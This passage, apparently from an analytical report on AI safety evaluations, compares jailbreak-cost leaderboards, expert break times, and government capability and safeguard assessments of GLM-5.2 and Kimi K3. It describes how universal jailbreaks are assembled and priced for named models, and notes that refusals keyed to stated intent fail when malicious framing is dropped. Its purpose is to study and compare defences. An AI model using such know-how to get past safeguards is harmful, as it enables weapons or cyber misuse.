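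### An open-weight model among closed ones

The last pair in the table shows a larger omission in the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, while GPT 5.6 Sol is available only through OpenAI's service. Their average scores differ by 0.2 points, and gpt-oss-120b is slightly ahead in the worst case.

This result is a good comparison of how the two models respond to the same requests, but it is misleading as a ranking of risk. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and retrain it to stop refusing, and the index doesn't account for this. The simulated deployments don't either, because they vary the scenario presented to the model but not who controls it. When EuroSafeAI shows results by developer, it also combines each developer's open and closed models into one grade.

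Concordia's first report has the same limitation. It found that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in capability and safety, although the strongest models were mostly proprietary and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. When an open-weight model and a proprietary model have equal Safety Scores, the score overstates the open-weight model's protection.

### The case for an open index

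EuroSafeAI's answer to much of this criticism is that its index is open to inspection. Companies usually choose the tests and weights for their own reports internally, and most public leaderboards show a final score without the evidence behind it. On EuroSafeAI's dashboard, a reader can open any category to see its benchmarks, each with a description and a link to the source, and can change the capability weight or switch to the worst case. The code, data and results are public. This openness makes it easy to find the imbalance in the loss-of-control score and to see that correcting it would change little.

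Emmerson and colleagues describe the index as a summary of available evidence, not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, and they accept that reasonable experts may choose different benchmarks. They also display results from a test of legitimate security questions that models should answer. Anthropic scores 54.6 and Mistral 98.8, almost the reverse of the main ranking. The test doesn't count towards the grade, but buyers can see from it that some of the models with the safest scores refuse more legitimate requests.

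This defence works only if people use the controls and understand them. To test this, the team recruited 21 people through convenience sampling, let them explore the dashboard freely and asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, but only ten did for understanding what it does not represent. Sixteen said they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking, and 15 said the dashboard encouraged them to check other reasonable settings. Twelve agreed it was clear that a single score is not enough to call an organisation safe.

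With so few participants, ten out of 21 could reflect anything from under 30% to nearly 70% of similar users. The answers are also self-reports, as the team acknowledges. A stronger study would ask people to predict which of two models ranks higher when the slider moves, or to say whether gpt-oss-120b is as safe to release as a closed model with the same grade, and count the correct answers.

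## Measuring safeguards by what it costs to defeat them

Both indices judge a model's safeguards by its answers to a fixed set of requests. An evaluator can instead measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Security engineers have long rated computer systems by this effort, which they call the work factor. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI applied the idea to four commercial AI models. Its AI Security Leaderboard ranks them by how much money an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

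### Why effort is more informative than a refusal rate

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts records both as failures. Allowing only one attempt separates them, but doesn't distinguish the second model from one that would refuse a thousand times. Counting the attempts until a model first complies distinguishes all three. The count also gives the result for any smaller number of attempts than the test allowed, whereas a success rate at one limit doesn't reveal the rate at another.

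In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each model 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one of the 360, so both had a refusal rate of 99.7%. The team then tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on both models. Eighteen were universal against Gemini, and none were universal against Sol.

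Fixed-attempt measures remain common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 51% against Astra and 95% against Neon. But real attempts aren't independent. The actual chance could be higher because attackers learn from failures, or lower because some requests may never succeed, so it has to be measured by running the longer attack.

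Measuring only the effort needed to break a model also has a flaw, because it doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would be impossible to break. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before generating any text. But it also flagged a question from FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed him to a less capable model, according to the show notes for his interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a fixed test, but it gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

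### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

The 360 requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. The team assembled its 1,000 random jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and an experienced tester used judgement to assemble 500 more. The team first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed again went on to all 72.

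The main figure is the money spent on random search against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The search found 63 jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,650. It found 18 for Gemini at $278 each, or about $5,000 in total.

An attacker needs one jailbreak, though, and 63 successes may be minor variants of a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who works through candidates in random order and stops at the first success:

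cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker then tries the remaining candidates on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and a fifth of candidates pass the first test. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts and costs $1.35. If one candidate in a hundred passes both tests, the expected cost of finding a successful one is $135. If the successful candidates overlap so much that they amount to half as many distinct ideas, the expected cost per distinct idea is $270.

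The table gives the estimates from this second method.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

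Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% intervals for the share of random jailbreaks that work are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. Grok also remained cheaper to break when the team varied the screening rules and the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. The size of the gap is less certain, because breaking Gemini costs 4.8 times as much as breaking Grok by the simple average, but between 2.3 and 3.6 times as much under the various screening rules.

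The order of domains depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, identifies cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at a simple average of $24. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards were defeated. The announcement also presents $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain tested, but the technical report requires success in only one domain and found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok.

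The AI judges that decide whether an answer counts as harmful help also make domains harder to compare. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was 11% in cyber and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were evenly distributed, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

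This can't fully explain why the biology safeguards held up. FAR.AI's tests of the older Grok 4.3 did find ten universal biology jailbreaks. Both Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, compared with less than 40% in any other domain. So the biology safeguards are probably stronger, but by an unknown margin. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the judges missed about the same share of successes for Grok 4.3 (23%) as for Gemini (25%).

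### What "more than $14,200" means

The $14,200 is a lower bound because Timm and colleagues calculate the expected cost from the highest success rate still compatible with their failed attempts. When a search fails n times in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, for example, as many as one candidate in 333 might work.

The bound is identical in all twelve cells where FAR.AI found nothing, including those for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects how long FAR.AI searched. A search twice as long that also found nothing would roughly double the bound, even with no change in the models.

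Therefore, nobody can use these results to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The true costs might be $20,000 for one and $2 million for the other, in either order, or neither model might have a universal jailbreak of this kind. The same applies to all four models in biology.

The $14,200 figure is also a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. The report overstates it by calling it the least an attacker will have to spend. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent a third of that would succeed about 28% of the time.

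FAR.AI says the costs differ between models by more than a hundredfold, a figure that compares the simple average of $58 with a bound from the second method. If Grok's costs also come from the second method, the bound is 139 times Grok's cost in chemistry, 104 times in the radiological and nuclear domain, 87 times in explosives and 69 times in cyber. These are minimum ratios, so the gap may well exceed a hundredfold in every domain, but the data show this only for chemistry and the radiological and nuclear domain.

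More importantly, the bound applies only to FAR.AI's kind of search, which excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time costs $1,200. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final version.

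According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 family in every testing round up to launch, some within hours, though with extensive inside access. According to the notes for Gleave's interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. These figures are consistent if inside knowledge saves a lot of time, but they leave a wide range for how long an outside attacker would need.

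### Expert hours and computation

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard reflects skill and adaptation, which FAR.AI's random search leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. A tester took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

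Differences within one model can be almost as large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that defeating a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

The time needed to break a safeguard is hard to reproduce. The 10-minute break used a weakness that was already public, and a tester who hadn't heard of it might have taken much longer. Testers also improve with practice, so the same number of hours measured two years apart does not mean the same level of protection. Neither comparison includes an estimate of how much the time would vary between experts.

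Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. They tested three kinds of attack on ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters and plotted how the share of successful requests changed as the attack used more computation. One summary figure is the computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

These curves can cross. The team compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. Under one attack, the original resisted better at small budgets and the safety-trained version at large ones. The most expensive attack worked better against the safety-trained version at every budget, succeeding on 67% of requests within ten steps, compared with 36% for the original. Which model has the better safeguards therefore depends on the attacker's method and budget, which a single figure for each model can't show. Within one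 model, the cost also varied about fivefold between harm categories.

Computation and dollar cost both depend on how much computation or money it takes to run the model, as well as on its safeguards. For the attack that used the most computation, the amount needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. But the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and needs roughly 15 times as much computation at each step, so most of the increase comes from its size. Likewise, if xAI halved its prices, the dollar cost of attacking Grok would halve even if its safeguards stayed the same. The total cost matters to an attacker, but a developer who wants to know whether its safeguards have improved should look at the number of attempts.

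Converting between the units requires assuming a price for computing and a wage for expert time. FAR.AI's dollar figures exclude labour and the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as a relative comparison for attackers who lack their tools. At $200 an hour, twenty minutes of a skilled person's time costs about $67, more than the $58 search. That time could still be worthwhile for an attacker, because expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks to 385 out of 500 for Grok and 231 out of 500 for Gemini.

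### From search cost to risk

A universal jailbreak is reusable, so many people can share the cost of finding it. If a thousand users split the cost, each pays $14.20 for a $14,200 search or about 6 cents for a $58 search, and neither amount would deter anyone with serious intentions.

The difference also matters if the developer keeps patching jailbreaks. Suppose a company patches each one after a week, and attackers must then start a new search. A year's access would cost at least $738,000 at the higher price and about $3,000 at the lower one. Sharing a jailbreak widely probably also gets it patched sooner, since the developer has more chances to notice it. The leaderboard doesn't account for any of this, so a company that patches within a day and one that never patches can have the same score.

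It also leaves out the cost of account bans. Gleave considers bans weak for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If users forfeited a $20 deposit after 50 harmful prompts, each prompt would cost an extra 40 cents. FAR.AI's random search sent Grok at least 40,000 prompts for about $3,650, or at most about 9 cents each, so the deposit would raise the cost per prompt more than fivefold.

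Timm and colleagues check that the answers an attacker pays for are detailed and relevant, but not whether they are accurate or give the user any uplift. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by as much as 92%, but newer work finds almost no loss in frontier models. Timm and colleagues also consider the gap between the models too large for a loss of accuracy to reverse.

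Search cost does not indicate how capable the four models are. Across the models in one public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A cheap jailbreak of a model that adds little to a web search may therefore matter less than an expensive jailbreak of a model that can plan a whole attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposed industry scale for rating single jailbreaks that does take into account the capability gained and the scope of the jailbreak.

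### Only as safe as the weakest model?

When FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, it claimed that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because an attacker refused by one model will try the next. The attacker may give up or attract attention along the way, but otherwise ends up at whichever model complies. Strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI would then divert attackers to Grok or Gemini without stopping them.

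This holds only if attackers can reach the weak model, can switch to it easily, and know or soon discover which model is weak. A public leaderboard helps them identify it, although anyone who tries several models would find it anyway. The weak model must also be capable enough for the attacker's task.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an attacker expects to gain $1 million from a successful attack, and can break one model for $58 and a more capable one for $14,200. The more capable model is worth the extra money if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1.4 percentage points. An attacker with $500 can only afford to break the first. The model that is cheapest to break therefore determines the risk from attackers with little money, and from all attackers when the models are about equally useful. Well-funded attackers will often prefer the most capable model they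 can break.

FAR.AI words its claim more carefully in the body of the announcement than in the headline. There it claims only that overall security depends heavily on whichever leading models are easiest to break and open to attackers.

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the covered types reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with public defences that competitors already use, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it. FAR.AI stresses that a model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack. Still, a pass mark suits the evidence better than a full ranking, because it doesn't require knowing which of the top two models ranks first. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public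 procurement or use it to decide which models to test further.

The capable model with the weakest safeguards may not be on the leaderboard. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version while it works out a fair standard for them, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The UK AI Security Institute finds that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker can already use an open-weight model instead of one from the four companies for any harm that a model of that age can assist with, so fixing the safeguards on Grok and Gemini would remove little of that risk. Gleave accepts much of this, and expects misuse to move to open-weight models if every American developer adopts the best available safeguards.

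Closed-model safeguards still matter for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. The institute argues that strong defences on the most capable systems create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. In cyber, the current gap between closed and open-weight models would make that buffer four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Only a few models have the new ability during those months, but one poorly protected model is enough to end the buffer early.

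## Government assessments that report capability and safeguards separately: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

FAR.AI left open-weight models off its leaderboard, but government institutes test them. On 17 July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an assessment of GLM-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai had released this open-weight model a month earlier. On 23 July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights.

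CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers overall capability, cyber capability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards in separate chapters, and does not combine them into one score. In the summary, CAISI calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and describes its safeguards and security as mixed. CAISI does not say whether the model is riskier than GPT-5.5.

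### A capability scale built on odds

CAISI combines each model's test results into a capability score using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as questions, so it can compare models that took partly different tests.

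In the version CAISI uses, a model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so raising θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

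Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task, or odds of 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, which is a chance of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. The same 400 points raise a 90% chance to only 99%, and a 1% chance to 9%.

This is an interval scale, because adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions the same. In an earlier evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 at 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4's, but it makes no sense to call GPT-5.5 58% more capable.

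The formula also assumes that the better of two models has the same odds advantage on every task. In the V4 evaluation, GPT-5.5's odds of success were 5.2 times V4's on a set of hacking puzzles, 1.5 times on software repairs and no higher on one mathematics contest. Both models solved 96% of the contest, which left little room for a lead, but V4 also seems relatively weak at hacking. An overall score doesn't show this weakness, and in the GLM-5.2 assessment CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

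### What GLM-5.2 can do

On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before it. On the cyber scale, it matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. The table gives some of the scores behind these estimates, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
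| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (translating software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics but well behind it in exploit building. All three American models beat GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests, which bear more directly on harm. The order among the American models is less clear. Mythos Preview has a large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on the puzzles, by a margin that could be chance.

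### Refusing requests but not tasks

To test safeguards against cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Its answers tended to be less detailed with the jailbreak than without it.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten agentic tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages for each, and counted how many messages the model completed before refusing. It never refused. An evaluator who ran only one of the two tests would reach a different conclusion depending on which they chose, because the model appears well guarded on the 30 requests but shows no effective safeguard on the ten tasks.

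CAISI attributes the difference to the lack of openly malicious framing in the exploit tasks. Security staff also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so a developer might reasonably allow the work. But a safeguard that responds mainly to stated intentions gives little protection against people who hide theirs. The ten exploit tasks are therefore the more relevant test for deliberate misuse, although the sample is small. With no refusals in ten tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%.

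In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer received the same score as an equally detailed correct one.

The hijacking tests measure whether an agent working through emails, calendar entries and documents follows instructions planted in them instead of its user's. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, it needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the closed American ones. These results matter more to a company that gives the model access to its email than to a regulator worried about misuse.

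The results also show that judging a model by its country of origin can be misleading. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The tests have changed since then, so the figures can't show exactly how much better GLM-5.2 is, but its safeguards against prompting are clearly stronger than the DeepSeek model's were.

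### Safeguards on and off

CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards (the filters and other protections around a model) switched off. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, it used the versions available to the public.

| Protection | Closed models, capability tests | Closed models, safeguard tests | GLM-5.2, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | On | On | On |
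| System-level safeguards | Off | On | None |

This is sensible because a capability test of GPT-5.5 with its filters on would partly measure the filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as anyone who downloads the model could, so GLM-5.2 had no such filters. Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 21.4 is for the model that anyone can download, but the closed models' scores are for versions that the public can't use. If safeguards lowered GPT-5.5's score by more than 47%, its public version would score below GLM-5.2. The threshold is 44% for Opus 4.8 and 63% for Mythos Preview.

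CAISI reports how many messages pass before a closed model's safeguards intervene, but not how far the exploit had progressed by then. Scoring the exploits that closed models build with their safeguards on would settle how the models compare in ordinary use. Mythos Preview, the strongest model on ExploitBench, is also not listed among the models in the safeguard tests, so there is no safeguard result to compare with its score of 57.2.

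### Reporting before and after mitigation

Several researchers at FAR.AI had already proposed that developers publish both kinds of result (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, so its results indicate how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail. The post-mitigation model has its refusal training and filters in place, and its results indicate how well those safeguards work.

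Bowen and colleagues set out what a developer should do in each of the four possible cases.

| | Strong refusal | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Hosted access and open release are both likely safe | Release may be safe, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability | Hosted access with restrictions, and protection of the weights | No release until safeguards improve |

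This scheme produces a recommendation for each model without converting capability and refusal to a common scale, but someone has to decide where to draw the lines between cells. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tried the scheme on four older models, using a multiple-choice chemistry test and a set of dangerous requests based on the same questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75% on the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other models each complied with less than 15%.

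The team set cutoffs at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which it describes as arbitrary. Under these cutoffs, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, o1 is suitable for controlled access, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini may be safe with broader access. If the accuracy cutoff were 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be classified with o1 as suitable for controlled access. The comparison of GPT-4o with Claude and Gemini doesn't depend on the cutoffs, because GPT-4o was more capable and more compliant than both.

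Bowen and colleagues had no access to pre-mitigation models, and found that other outside evaluators mostly tested released versions too. CAISI's access to closed models without their system-level safeguards is therefore an advance. CAISI's capability tests still don't meet the FAR.AI definition, because the models kept their refusal training. Bowen and colleagues had criticised Meta on the same point, because the models it tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

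Developers often publish much less. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those 31 models had results at launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Z.ai reported no cyber, hijacking or safeguard benchmark results for GLM-5.2.

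### The joint test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on two tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

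The leading American models completed 1.7 times as many steps as Kimi K3 on average. The difference in completed attacks is much larger. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. An attacker who wants control of the network may gain little from a run that stalls at step 17, so completions are probably the better guide to harm. But they are less precise, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

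ExploitBench raises the same problem. It tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model collects flags for its progress on each flaw, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target, and its score is the share of flags collected. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on any flaw. The leading American models did so on 20 of the 41. An attacker who needs a finished exploit and can't complete one by hand therefore gains little from Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

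UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They tested it in a simulation with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended networks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4 in CAISI's own earlier report and 24 in the joint one, which does not explain the change. If both scores have a standard error of about 0.9 points, the change is about twice its own standard error. It could be due to chance, but a change in the test set-up, such as the software around the model or the limit on messages, would also explain it. GLM-5.2 ranks below Kimi K3 with either score, but a reader who used the earlier one would put Kimi K3's lead at 10.6 points instead of 8, about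 a third too large.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score warrants more caution because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Item response theory can estimate a model's overall score from one benchmark, but here that requires assuming that skill at building exploits predicts skill at other cyber tasks. That assumption can fail. Mythos Preview has a large lead over GPT-5.5 in building exploits, but not in solving the hacking puzzles. UK AISI and CAISI give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models, which accounts for the small number of tasks but not necessarily for this difference between skills.

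### Eight months behind?

CAISI's best-known comparison measures capability in months behind the frontier. In May 2026 it announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months, because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI added that, according to DeepSeek's own test results, V4 was about as capable as models only two months old.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting the lag at roughly three to six months.

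Brand and Lambert (2026) make the most specific criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, where they attribute V4's low score to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 and estimated the rest. It keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can't check it. It also scored ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, differently from the public leaderboards.

These three benchmarks decide the result. CAISI weights five subject areas equally and splits each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. The disputed three are the only benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning and one of the two for software, so they carry half the total weight. V4 trailed Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old, by 14 to 17 points on each of them. On the other six, V4 led on four and trailed on two, and no gap was larger than five points.

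However, leaving out the disputed benchmarks would not give a neutral answer, because both models score 90% or more on four of the remaining six, so those four can hardly separate strong models. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it had the results. A private test is hard for outsiders to check, but it is also hard for developers to train on. CAISI applied its ARC-AGI-2 scoring to every model, so V4's score was not the only one it lowered. A reader commenting under *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, notes that CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79%, while the official figure was 85%.

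The same analysis supports CAISI's emphasis on private tests. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Some of that difference may be measurement error, because outside companies often host the open models for private tests and may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

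Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI uses a simple software set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Better elicitation would raise scores, but closed models would improve too. The two writers disagree about how large the true gap is.

The other complaint is that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests this, and points out that an independent index by Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap where CAISI shows a widening one. The suspicion has some basis, since the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. But CAISI later reported that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.2,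 of four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks.

Part of the dispute is about how to measure a lag in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the writer scaling01 explains that a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader, so counting from the next weaker leading model overstates the lag and counting from the next stronger one understates it. The research group Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its capability index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, so Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind by the first comparison and five months behind by the second. The uncertainty in the scores is even larger, since Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148 to 159, which is wide enough to include GPT-5.5. Fitting a smooth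 trend, as scaling01 recommends and CAISI does, avoids an arbitrary choice between the two comparisons.

Even a precise measure of how far one model's capability lags another's would be a poor measure of risk. The lag can grow because the leading model improved, while the model behind it stays as dangerous as before. It also doesn't reflect safeguards or price. At advertised rates, UK AISI puts a full-length run of its network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

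### Doing without an overall rank

CAISI reports capability and safeguard results separately, so it doesn't have to decide how many refusals offset a more powerful exploit. Readers can apply the results to their own circumstances, and critics can challenge one test without having to work through a formula that combines them all. A single risk score would also invite more of the suspicion that the eight-month figure attracted, because CAISI is part of a government that competes with China.

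The separate results still support some rankings. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both joint cyber tests, neither model's safeguards prevented agentic exploit work, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, as Z.ai had done with GLM-5.2's. Kimi K3 therefore poses the greater risk of cyber misuse once its weights are released. GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests, but this hardly changes the ranking because anyone who downloads the model can remove that behaviour.

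Comparing either model with GPT-5.5 is harder, and the answer depends on what the attacker needs. If partial exploits are useful, GLM-5.2 is riskier when safeguards remove more than about half of GPT-5.5's ability. If only finished exploits matter, GPT-5.5 is riskier if it still produces a few with its safeguards on, because GLM-5.2 produced none. Few of CAISI's readers will work this out, although the published figures allow it.

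Most people are likely to focus on whichever measure strikes them. The Decoder presented the results as showing that Kimi K3 trails far behind the leading American models. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, stressed that safeguards had failed to block offensive work and that anyone could download the model in four days. Both accounts fit the evidence, but a reader of the first would worry much less than a reader of the second.

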